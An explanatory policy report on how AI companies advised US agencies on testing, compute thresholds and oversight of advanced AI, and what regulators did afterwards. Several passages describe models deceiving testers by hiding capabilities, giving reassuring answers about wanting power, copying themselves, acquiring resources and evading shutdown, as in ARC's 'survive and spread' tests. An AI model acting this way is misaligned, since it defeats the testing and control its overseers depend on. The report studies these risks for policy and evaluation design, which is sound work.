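Anthropic asked the government to fund tests for "critical risks from advanced AI", and named deception and autonomy as examples. For autonomy, it suggested testing whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn money, design weapons, or launch cyberattacks. For persuasion and manipulation, it suggested measuring how much a model changed the beliefs of a varied group of people on some topic.

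Anthropic did not describe a comparable test for deception. A model may be dangerously good at changing people's minds without deceiving them, since it could use true arguments. The harder problem is a model that misleads its own testers, for example by hiding what it can do. Anthropic thought interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, might eventually help with this, but the method wasn't ready.

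For one of its existing tests, Anthropic had used a language model to write true-or-false statements that probed for worrying traits, including a desire for power. Human and machine judgments agreed 90 to 100% of the time that the statements tested what they were supposed to. This shows that the statements were relevant, but not that a model's answers would match its behavior. A deceptive model would have a reason to give reassuring answers.

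#### "Survive and spread"

Since November 2022, Anthropic had been working with ARC to find out whether its models could "survive and spread", meaning copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. A model that could do this might get money, rent servers and keep running after its developer had tried to shut it down. ARC had reported in March 2023 that Claude couldn't yet do this. Anthropic's comment left out the results and described what the company had learned from the work, mostly about how difficult the testing was.

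The main difficulty was capabilities elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model has but doesn't readily show. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly. Anthropic found that ARC still relied heavily on Anthropic's staff, who knew best how to get good work out of the model. This took a lot of the company's time and created a conflict of interest, because the people helping the auditor worked for the company being audited. Anthropic suggested that companies and auditors temporarily exchange staff, which would make auditors more skilled but not necessarily more independent.

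Anthropic also wrote that auditors will miss too much if they use a model only as ordinary customers do, or run a test only once. It said they need to be able to fine-tune the model, because a little extra training can bring out new abilities, and a criminal with a stolen copy could do the same. But Anthropic said it couldn't keep the weights secure if outside companies regularly handled them. Its compromise was to build ARC an API for fine-tuning a model without seeing the weights. This would have been a considerable improvement on the best-known outside test of the time, in which ARC couldn't fine-tune GPT-4.

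Anthropic warned that many people outside the labs thought AI testing was more mature than it was, and thought precise tests existed for whatever policymakers cared about. "Neither of these things are true," it wrote. Even BBQ, a fairly ordinary benchmark for social bias, had taken about two and a half person-years to build. The warning was useful, but it also gave reason to doubt that the risk threshold would arrive soon.

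### Funding for NIST

Anthropic wanted NIST to do much of the work of developing these tests. Its April memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), asked Congress to give the agency's AI programs $15 million more than in 2023 and 22 more positions, which would have roughly doubled their staff. NIST had already requested $5 million and about 11 positions of that increase.

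NIST would use the money to catalog existing tests, check whether they were scientifically valid, and design new ones. It would also build a voluntary testbed for language models, similar to its long-running program for comparing face recognition systems. Developers could use it to find faults in their models before release and see how they compared with others. According to the memo, Congress last met NIST's AI funding request in full for its 2020 budget submission, and funding stagnated from 2022 to 2023.

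Anthropic described the idea as "shovel ready" in *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), a post that accompanied the memo. The company contrasted the idea with calls for new agencies, international laws and a pause in AI development, which would all take longer to arrange. It also argued that regulators can't enforce a safety threshold without a way to measure whether a model meets it.

The proposed increase in NIST's funding was smaller than the cost of training a single AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power AI models use, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". Better tests at public expense would have benefited Anthropic, but also everyone else, and publicly funded testers would have depended less on the labs. Without some investment of this kind, the proposals for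 outside red teaming and a risk threshold could hardly have taken effect.

### The limits Anthropic asked for

Anthropic opposed any immediate requirement that models be interpretable. Developers couldn't explain how their large models reached their answers, and researchers hadn't agreed how to measure interpretability. A strict rule would have amounted to a ban on large language models. Opposing the requirement suited Anthropic commercially, but its account of the science was right. It accepted that regulators might later require models above a certain level of capability to be explainable to some degree, and it wanted the government to fund research to make this possible.

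Anthropic's view on liability is more debatable. It argued that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the law shouldn't hold them solely responsible for all harm. It said that companies that build products on a model, and the people who use those products, should share the responsibility, with their share depending on factors such as how far they had customized the model and how well they had checked their customers.

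This makes sense if, for instance, a bank uses a chatbot to reject loan applications unfairly, but it works less well for catastrophic risk. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the ability came from the developer's training, and a small company that built an app on the model could not have prevented the harm or paid for it. Elsewhere in the comment, Anthropic partly made up for this by suggesting that carefully designed penalties for failing to evaluate a model and disclose its risks might be a useful incentive. Such penalties would give a developer a reason to look for dangers even if it shared liability for the results.

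Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety cooperation antitrust law allows, but did not ask for an exemption. Competitors who agree to limit what they sell can be breaking the law, and an agreement among AI companies to delay dangerous models might look like that. The guidance would need to be fairly precise. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can copy itself is unlikely to hurt customers, but agreeing on release dates might, even if the companies said it was for safety.

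Anthropic also wanted audits to be "robust but lightweight" and to reveal as little proprietary information as possible. It asked policymakers not to set static standards while the science was changing quickly. That is good advice for test methods, but a threshold for halting a release has to be fixed when someone applies it, or developers won't know what they have to meet.

### The 10^26 threshold

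Anthropic suggested 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) as "a plausible bar for now" for which training runs count as large enough to register. One FLOP is a basic arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Anthropic used the same figure in proposing which training runs should lead to a new round of audits.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the computing power used in training, or compute, is:

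compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that the model learns, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects it. Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion training tokens (2×10^13):

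6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 FLOP

The developer would have to register this run, but not a run that trained the same model on half as much data, which would take only 6×10^25 FLOP.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the training run. The model in the example would need almost six times as much. Anthropic's threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so it would not have affected any model then on the market, including Anthropic's own. OpenAI's proposed license would not have affected those models either.

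#### Anthropic's case against compute thresholds

In its answer to another of NTIA's questions, Anthropic argued against thresholds based on model size or compute. It wrote that they go out of date quickly, and that regulators should look at "what actually makes models (of any size) dangerous: their capabilities". It said broad rules based mainly on compute would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

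The two positions are partly compatible. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, but the developer knows fairly well how much compute it plans to use, so compute is a reasonable basis for deciding which training runs to ask about. It's a much worse basis for deciding which models are safe to release, and Anthropic didn't propose using it for that. Anthropic called compute an imperfect proxy and a stopgap until better tests were available.

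The audits are harder to reconcile with its argument. They would take place partly after training, when testers could examine the model itself, yet the amount of compute would still determine which models they examined. A model just under the threshold might never be examined closely, however dangerous it was. Anthropic defended using compute this way only as a temporary measure, and did not say what would end it. If the better tests were slow to arrive, the measure could easily become permanent.

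Developers can also get around such a line. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating the computing power that models use after training, cites four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it has already trained, or let a model use more computing power when it answers. A developer acting in good faith might do any of these just to save money.

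### The same figure in later law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It came four and a half months after Anthropic's comment. The order used the figure as an interim definition until the Department of Commerce wrote its own, much as Anthropic had suggested using it for the time being. Several later rules contain it too:

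| Rule | Training compute | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal (June 2023) | 10^26 or more | Registration before training, and new audits |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Extra duties for models presumed to pose "systemic risk" |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Requirements for "controlled models" |
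| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Safety duties for large developers |

The entry on the AI Diffusion Framework comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which forecasts how many models the various thresholds will cover. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, confirms that in October 2026 California and New York still set their thresholds at 10^26, and the EU at 10^25.

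No public record found for this report links the order's threshold to Anthropic's comment, and there is a simpler explanation for the match. The first power of ten above GPT-4's estimated compute is 10^26, so anyone who wanted a round number that covered only the next generation of models would probably have picked it. The states could then have copied the order. Anthropic's comment may have helped make the figure familiar to officials, but the match alone can't show that.

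The figure has also lasted better than the duties Anthropic attached to it. SB 53 places its most significant duties on developers that exceed both the compute threshold and a revenue threshold, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Anthropic (2025), which endorsed the bill, says these developers must publish their safety frameworks, report on their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, as Anthropic had recommended in 2023.

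But those duties don't include registering a training run in advance or passing an outside red-teaming test before release. An earlier version of the law would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, quoted by the National Law Review, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill had very similar thresholds.

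Legislators have tried to close some of the gaps in the compute threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that California counts the compute used in later fine-tuning as well as initial training. New York's bill extended to smaller models trained on the outputs of large ones, a method called distillation. Both changes make the threshold harder to avoid but also harder for outsiders to check.

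#### How many models exceed it

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* identified Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI had released that February, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order. Epoch AI knew of no model released above the order's main threshold while it was in force, although developers might have had to report training runs still under way.

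Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The figure of 30 is the best available for late 2026, but it's a projection rather than a count because most leading developers keep their training compute secret. Outside estimates can also be too rough to show whether a particular model is above the threshold. Epoch AI estimated Claude Opus 4's training compute at 1.5×10^26 but called the figure speculative. It thought the true value was probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26, so an official relying on that estimate couldn't have told whether the law applied.

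Anthropic has since disclosed that it uses less compute than outsiders assumed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 threshold could miss powerful models. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figures include training after the initial run. Vladimir Nesov replied there that because McCandlish said only "most", Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

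Anthropic's own models could advance the frontier without reaching the compute threshold it had suggested, which is good evidence for what it told NTIA in 2023 about the weakness of such thresholds. The company called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

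David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the lower threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded labs an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him saying that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold. He is right that many more developers would be affected. Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The cost to them would depend on what the law requires. A small company could fill in Anthropic's registration form in a few days, but might struggle to pay for outside red teaming before every release.

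## Google's case for existing agencies over a single AI regulator

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all asked the government to pay special attention to the largest AI models. Google's June 2023 comment to NTIA started instead with the many ordinary uses of AI. Google wanted the agencies that already oversee banks, hospitals and other industries to regulate how those industries use AI, with technical help from NIST. It rejected the idea of a new "Department of AI".

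Google disagreed with OpenAI and Microsoft on this, but by less than the headline of Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* suggests. The article presents the disagreement as a direct clash.

### How hub-and-spoke oversight would work

Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" approach, with a central technical agency such as NIST as the hub and existing regulators as the spokes, each overseeing AI in its own sector. NIST would issue technical guidance to the other agencies on managing AI risks, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*. NIST isn't a regulator, so any order, fine or ban would have to come from one of the sector regulators.

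NIST might, for example, publish methods for measuring how often the AI a bank uses to decide who gets a loan is wrong, and whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could then use those methods when it enforces lending law, which already requires lenders to tell applicants why they were rejected. Goodman cites the bureau's September 2023 guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI, which did not require a new agency.

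Google objected that a new agency would write "upstream rules that are not adaptable to the diverse contexts" in which people use AI. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told The Washington Post that "we need regulators who understand the unique nuances" of each sector, according to Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI*.

A made-up example from health care shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose two AI tools each screen the same 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have cancer:

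| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 1 | 5 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Total errors | 51 | 15 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Tool B is more accurate, but a medical regulator would probably prefer Tool A, because a missed cancer can kill the patient, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan. If the tools were instead checking 1,000 card payments, 10 of them fraudulent, a bank might reasonably choose Tool B, because refunding five fraud victims is easier than placating 50 honest customers whose cards it has blocked.

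If an AI agency set one accuracy limit for both medicine and banking, the limit would be wrong for at least one of them. The agency could hire doctors and bankers and write separate rules, but it would then duplicate the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the banking regulators, and companies would have to satisfy two authorities.

A sector regulator also knows what the AI would replace. Torres reports that Google wanted policymakers to recognize that even imperfect AI can improve services, make them more widely available and cut costs. A tool that misses one cancer in ten may be worse than a good radiologist but still very useful in a clinic that has no radiologist.

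Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington with no stake in Google's products, made a similar argument. She agreed that companies shouldn't deploy AI systems without some kind of certification, but she thought the process should depend on what the system is for. She also wanted existing agencies to keep their jurisdiction and "assert it", Newsio reports. So preferring existing agencies doesn't have to mean preferring light regulation.

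Relying on existing agencies requires them to understand AI, and Goodman found that not all of them had the expertise. Google accepted this point, at least in general terms. According to Torres, the company called for more technical and human capacity to manage AI risks.

### Models that belong to no sector

The main difficulty with hub-and-spoke oversight is that a general-purpose model can be dangerous before any sector regulator has a reason to look at it.

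Suppose a company finishes training a model that is very good at breaking into computers. If no hospital or bank has bought it, the FDA has no medical device to review and the banking regulators have nothing to inspect. NIST could publish a test for hacking ability, but it couldn't make the company run the test or delay the release if the result was alarming. If someone then stole the model, or misused it through an ordinary chat service, the police could go after the criminal, but no regulator in Google's scheme would clearly have had the job of preventing the crime.

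Sector regulators would also struggle after a model's release. If 50 companies in different industries built products on the same flawed model, their regulators might all miss the flaw, or several might find it separately and give the developer conflicting instructions. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, warned NTIA of a "regulatory vacuum" for general-purpose AI if the US had no cross-sector rules. Goodman quotes its concern that developers would then compete by lowering their standards.

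Public Knowledge (2023), a consumer advocacy group, proposed combining sector regulators with a new central AI regulator. The sector regulators would deal with immediate and foreseeable harms, while the central regulator would build expertise and monitor the whole industry. This would make a regulator responsible for the model itself, but Google was trying to avoid this kind of new body.

#### Google's reply

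Newsio, Torres, Search Engine Journal and Goodman all describe Google's comment, but none reports a reply to this objection. The closest is Walker's interview with The Washington Post. According to Newsio, he said he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models, but that the government should look "more holistically" at the technology. He also thought NIST was already well placed to take the lead.

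This was a large concession, since OpenAI and Microsoft were asking for the licensing of powerful models. But it was a remark to a newspaper, and "not opposed" is much weaker than a request. An official who read only the hub-and-spoke passage of the comment would have had little reason to think that Google could accept a licensing agency.

Walker's remark does show that the two approaches are compatible. Existing agencies could oversee the uses of AI while one body licensed the few most powerful models. Microsoft's plan was close to this, because it left applications to existing law. In a blog post that Newsio quotes, OpenAI's leaders had called for an international authority, similar to the one for nuclear energy, to inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Neither company had proposed that a new agency take over the regulation of medical devices or mortgages.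 Google's best arguments are about such products, so they are strong against a department that regulates all AI but much weaker against a license for frontier models.

The government could also have dealt with frontier models without creating an agency. The reports that President Biden's executive order later required went to the Department of Commerce, which has existed for more than a century. Google's proposal lacked an agency with legal power over the models themselves. Congress could have given that power to an existing agency as easily as to a new one, but NIST would have needed far more authority than it had in 2023.

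#### The most capable models

Google was more specific about frontier models in a later comment to NTIA on whether developers should publish model weights. Google (2024) wrote that developers would have to meet "a very high safety threshold" before releasing a frontier model's weights. It said it supported caution because it expected rapid advances, "not because existing models are inherently dangerous".

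By that reasoning, a model may need special care because of what it can do, regardless of sector and before anyone has decided what to use it for. But Google was describing how responsible developers should behave, and in this passage it didn't name a regulator to set the threshold or check whether a developer had met it.

### Assessments, audits and liability

According to Torres, Google suggested that those who deploy high-risk AI systems should provide documentation and undergo independent risk assessments. This put the duty mainly on the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, while Anthropic's proposal for outside red teaming put it on the developer.

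Deployers are the right people to assess many risks. A hospital, for example, knows which patients it treats and how its doctors will use the AI's advice. But it can't realistically find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it would have no reason to try. Google also supported risk-based assessments during development, though Torres mentions independent assessors only in connection with deployers.

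On audits and certificates, Google agreed that they could help show that a system is trustworthy. Search Engine Journal reports that it also warned of practical difficulties, because so many things affect how risky a system is, and recommended concentrating on the most important ones. Goodman, who cites the filing as Google DeepMind's, mentions three trade-offs that Google raised:

- **Collecting less data against accuracy:** A company that collects less personal information protects privacy better, but its model may make more mistakes.
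- **Transparency against accuracy:** A simple model is easier to explain, but a complicated one may perform better.
- **Transparency against security:** A bank that explains exactly how it detects fraud will help customers understand its decisions, and will help fraudsters too.

These trade-offs support Google's view that the right balance differs between industries, but they can also become an excuse for disclosing very little. Google suggested that a useful disclosure might explain the "general logic and assumptions" of an AI application and the inputs that usually influence its results most. It also suggested listing inputs that people might expect but that the developer had left out, such as race or gender. This information would help someone challenge a loan decision, but an official would learn very little from it about whether a frontier model could copy itself or deceive its testers.

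The published accounts contain much less about liability. Torres reports that Google wanted policymakers to remove legal barriers to companies' accountability work, and Search Engine Journal reports that it wanted clarity on how existing laws apply to AI. Neither reports Google's view on who should pay when a model causes harm. Anthropic, by contrast, had argued for dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

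Google wanted industry and others to develop technical standards by consensus. It also wanted the US to work with its allies on common approaches to regulation that reflect democratic values. Such cooperation would help a company that sells the same product in dozens of countries, and could prevent conflicting tests. It was much less ambitious than the international authority that OpenAI's leaders wanted, which would have had the power to inspect AI systems and restrict their deployment.

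Google also wanted to keep rules written with chatbots in mind from applying to other kinds of AI. Torres reports that Google distinguished generative AI from other kinds and said new regulation shouldn't hinder products such as Search, Gmail, Maps and Translate. A license limited to frontier models, as OpenAI proposed, would rarely have affected these products.

### Google's answer to the White House

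Google repeated its opposition to a single regulator in its July 2023 filing with OSTP. According to MeriTalk, Google and IBM both strongly opposed an AI "super regulator" and supported flexible rules based on risk, like NIST's voluntary framework, which they wanted the government to implement in full. IBM wanted "every agency to be an AI agency".

In a filing mostly about the federal AI workforce, Google also asked Congress to authorize and fund a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing power and data. Google proposed a National AI Security and Competitiveness Council to look for gaps in AI research and development.

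MeriTalk's story contains no statement from Google about severe risk, although OSTP had asked about national security risks. The proposed council had "security" in its name, but the job MeriTalk describes is about research gaps and doesn't include examining dangerous models. A short news story could easily have left out a paragraph on biological weapons or loss of control, so the omission is only weak evidence that Google didn't raise them. Still, there is no sign that Google told the White House more about severe risk than it had told NTIA.

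### What NTIA made of the dispute

Goodman's March 2024 report covers about 1,250 comments from individuals and 175 from organizations. Nearly half of the organizations were from industry. Many people wrote about other subjects, and about 47% of the individual commenters were alarmed that AI companies were training models on copyrighted work without permission, payment or credit.

A summary published with NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) describes the original request as asking about "regulatory requirements such as audits or licensing". This overstates what the request covered, since it was the respondents who raised licensing.

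#### Licensing

Goodman found "strong support from some commentators" for licensing high-risk foundation models, or at least reviewing them closely before deployment. She said they usually saw this as a way to address "alleged catastrophic risks". The word "alleged" suggests some doubt, but elsewhere she listed "obstacles to reliable control by humans" among the potential harms she called well documented.

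She cited the familiar concern that licensing would protect established companies. Generally Intelligent, the AI company that later became Imbue, was among the opponents of licensing. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, pointed out that requiring a license could delay not only new products but also corrections to products already in use. That is a good argument for letting developers fix a licensed model without applying again.

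Goodman concluded that the government had to balance the benefits of proof before release against the need to keep the market open to newcomers. She thought requiring certificates for all AI systems would be impractical.

#### A central agency

Goodman cited Google's hub-and-spoke proposal for regulating AI alongside several proposals for stronger central oversight. Researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted a "meta-agency" that would write basic safety rules and lend its expertise to other agencies. Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, suggested considering a new independent agency or a cabinet-level position. Goodman also cited Microsoft's support for a new licensing body. She didn't count how many commenters favored each approach, so her report doesn't show whether Google's position was popular.

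She agreed with Google that oversight often requires knowledge of a particular sector. But she wrote that foundation models pose risks across sectors, and that agencies would probably need more capacity and possibly new legal powers. She proposed combining sector regulators with some "cross-sectoral" capacity in the federal government, "whether located in existing agencies or new bodies", which left open whether to create a new agency.

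NTIA's eight recommendations fell into three groups:

- **Guidance:** Agencies should help develop guidelines for audits, standard disclosures about AI systems, and recommendations on how liability law applies to AI.
- **Support:** The government should pay for people, testing tools and research.
- **Requirements:** Agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed, the government should strengthen its cross-sectoral capacity, and federal suppliers and grant recipients should have to follow sound AI practices.

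NTIA supported the basic structure Google wanted, with sector regulators in the lead and technical support from the center. But the central role NTIA described could be considerably stronger than that of Google's hub. Besides keeping registries, it could include overseeing evaluation, certification and disclosure "as needed", which might cover some of the work of a licensing agency. NTIA also thought that highly capable models might deserve extra scrutiny because of their abilities, whatever their use. This came closer to addressing models that belong to no sector than Google's proposal had, although NTIA didn't say which agency should scrutinize them.

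#### What happened to the recommendations

NTIA could only advise, so most of its recommendations depended on other agencies or Congress to act. NIST had already set up the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024 to study and test advanced models, and Goodman welcomed it as an important step. The guidance on audits relied partly on work that Biden's executive order had assigned to NIST, so it lost some of its support when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

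In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it at NIST, where companies could voluntarily have their models tested. The White House budget office also addressed contracting, the subject of another recommendation. It issued rules in 2024 for the AI that federal agencies use and buy, then replaced them in April 2025 with looser ones that still require agencies to test high-impact systems before using them.

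The federal government therefore ended up with something closer to Google's hub than to the licensing agency Microsoft wanted. NIST had a team that could test frontier models but couldn't stop a company from releasing one. The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October 2026 would have given the government that power in limited circumstances, more than three years after Walker said he was "not opposed" to a licensing regulator.

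## What the four companies told NIST about testing for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's license, Microsoft's capability threshold and Anthropic's rule for halting release all depended on a reliable way to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. NIST asked how to do that, and all four companies answered on February 2, 2024.

OpenAI gave the most specific answer. It described an experiment on whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack, and explained what red teaming can't show. Microsoft wrote much more, mostly about why existing tests are unreliable and who should run better ones. Axios' *AI standards please, tech industry tells NIST* (2024) summarizes Anthropic's and Google's filings in a sentence each. Anthropic wanted NIST to build a standardized benchmark, and Google wanted a general roadmap that would fit with other countries' standards.

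### OpenAI's four risk areas

In OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), the company introduced its Preparedness Framework, a policy from December 2023 for tracking and reducing "catastrophically dangerous risks". It covered four areas:

- **Cybersecurity:** whether a model could help someone break into computer systems.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats:** whether it could help someone make or use such a weapon.
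- **Persuasion:** whether it could change people's beliefs or get them to act against their interests.
- **Model autonomy:** whether it could operate without human direction, for example by copying itself or avoiding shutdown.

OpenAI also promised to look for "unknown unknown" risks. It deserves some credit for raising autonomy, since NIST hadn't asked about loss of control. But it only mentioned autonomy, and all its detail about dangerous capability evaluations was about biology.

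The framework also contained a rule for acting on the results. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each area. It would release the model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and continue developing it only if every rating was high or lower. The filing linked to the framework but left out this rule, which would probably have been more useful than the list of areas to an official writing a testing standard.

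OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, which it left to its ordinary usage policies, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research. It replaced autonomy with a narrower category, AI self-improvement, which covers whether a model can speed up AI research. It also reduced the four ratings to two thresholds, high and critical. A model that reaches the high threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical threshold also needs them during development.

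### Measuring risk against what people can do without AI

OpenAI's most important advice to NIST was to measure the risk a model adds, which researchers call uplift:

uplift = people's results with the model − people's results without it

A chatbot that explains how a disease spreads adds little danger if the same explanation is in every library. Testing only the chatbot's answers would therefore exaggerate the danger.

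OpenAI used this method in a study of biological threats that it published two days before the NIST deadline. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half to a control group that could use the internet, scientific databases and articles, but no AI. The other half could also use GPT-4. OpenAI taught participants how to get better answers from the model, and outside biosecurity experts helped design the tasks and grade the results.

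GPT-4 raised the experts' average score for accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. It raised their average scores for completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. OpenAI told NIST that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in access to information, and called the result inconclusive and a starting point for more research.

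"At most" was too strong for a study of this size. Suppose that the experts' scores typically varied by about 2 points, with 25 experts in each group. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone tends to move the difference between the two averages, would be:

2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57 points

The 95% confidence interval for the measured gain runs from roughly −0.2 to 2.0 points, so the study could not distinguish a model that doesn't help at all from one that adds 2 points out of 10. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points, OpenAI would have needed about 80 experts in each group.

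OpenAI told NIST that such studies require many participants, a lot of each participant's time, and strict security, so they tend to be small. It had found few ways to cut the cost, and asked NIST to take this into account when designing standards. That was reasonable, but a standard that accepts small studies also has to specify what developers may conclude from them. Otherwise, developers could save money and get a reassuring result by recruiting too few people.

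OpenAI was more careful about what its scores meant. It wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information it would take to significantly increase the risk of an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so a better plan on paper might make no difference. But a small average gain could include a large gain at the step where most attackers fail. OpenAI also warned that new technologies might make it easier to turn online information into a physical threat, which would make the same model more dangerous.

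The choice of baseline matters too, because if developers compared each new model with the best one already available, ten releases in a row could each add 0.3 points and look harmless but add 3 points in total. OpenAI avoided this problem by giving its control group no AI. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy also used a baseline without AI, such as search engines and textbooks. NIST could usefully have made this a rule, because a company under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to prefer comparing its new model with existing ones.

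### Biological risk since 2025

The GPT-4 result is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that they treat as potentially dangerous in biology.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people acquire biological weapons, along with virology tasks, expert red teaming, and tests of whether it could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help to require ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, so it released the model in May 2025 with that level's stricter safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having reached its high threshold for biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help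 a novice cause severe biological harm.

The models had improved, but the companies had also changed how they dealt with uncertainty. In 2024, OpenAI reported an inconclusive result as a mild uplift and announced no new safeguards in response. In 2025, both companies added safeguards because their results were inconclusive. The newer approach is better for catastrophic risk, because wrongly judging a model safe could kill many people, while wrongly judging it dangerous mostly costs money and inconveniences legitimate biologists.

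More capable models have made the testing harder. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic that this 2026 model probably falls short of CB-2, one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological risk. But it said the same level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models, especially as developers have less time to test before release. It called for Anthropic to run larger studies with human participants, the expensive kind of test that OpenAI had described to NIST two years earlier.

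### What red teaming can't show

OpenAI and Microsoft both warned NIST not to expect too much from red teaming. Both used the definition of red teaming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they had founded with Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI wrote that red teaming can find a harmful behavior but can't measure how likely it is or how severe the harm would be. Suppose that a certain kind of request gets past a model's safeguards once in 1,000 attempts. If a red team makes 200 such requests, the chance that it sees no failure is:

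0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

The team would miss the problem 82% of the time. It would need about 3,000 attempts to bring that down to 5%. If users made a million such requests after release, about 1,000 would succeed. Skilled testers don't choose requests at random, so they should do better. But a report that found no failures would still be weak evidence that a rare one doesn't exist.

OpenAI treated red teaming as the first stage of testing. Experts look for problems across many subjects, and developers use what they find as "seeds" for a larger set of similar examples. Domain experts label these examples, and the developer can run the finished set on every later model to compare how often each one fails.

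Microsoft (2024) agreed that red teaming should lead to systematic measurement. It said red teaming was most useful for new risks, new kinds of systems and high-impact misuse such as the spread of CBRN weapons. It recommended repeated measurement and monitoring for rechecking known problems and detecting attacks on a product already in use, because a red team examines a system at only one point in time.

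OpenAI also pointed out that models often change after release, and that companies building products on them may change how safe they are. A test done in January may therefore be a poor guide to the product people are using in June. For this reason, OpenAI expected developers who build on its models to do their own red teaming. That makes sense for a medical chatbot but much less for biological weapons, because a small developer has neither the experts to test for a dangerous ability nor a realistic way to remove it from someone else's model.

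These warnings imply that a law requiring developers only to "red-team" a model would be easy to satisfy, and that complying with it would show very little. To be informative, the law would have to specify which dangers to look for, how hard to look, and what to measure afterwards.

### Who should do the testing

OpenAI wanted domain experts, such as biologists, who know what a dangerous answer looks like, to work with AI experts, who know how to get the best performance out of a model. It thought outside organizations should supply more domain experts, and urged NIST to help expand and diversify the pool. OpenAI still chose the members of its own Red Teaming Network, looking for people with relevant expertise, varied backgrounds and no conflicts of interest.

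Microsoft relied more on its own staff. It required an independent internal team to red-team high-risk systems. To keep the team independent, Microsoft usually had it report to a different executive from the one in charge of the product. This protects testers from pressure by a product manager with a deadline, but not by a chief executive who wants the product released. Microsoft took the idea of an independent team from banking, where regulators expect a separate team to check a bank's financial models, but banks also have outside examiners who can punish them.

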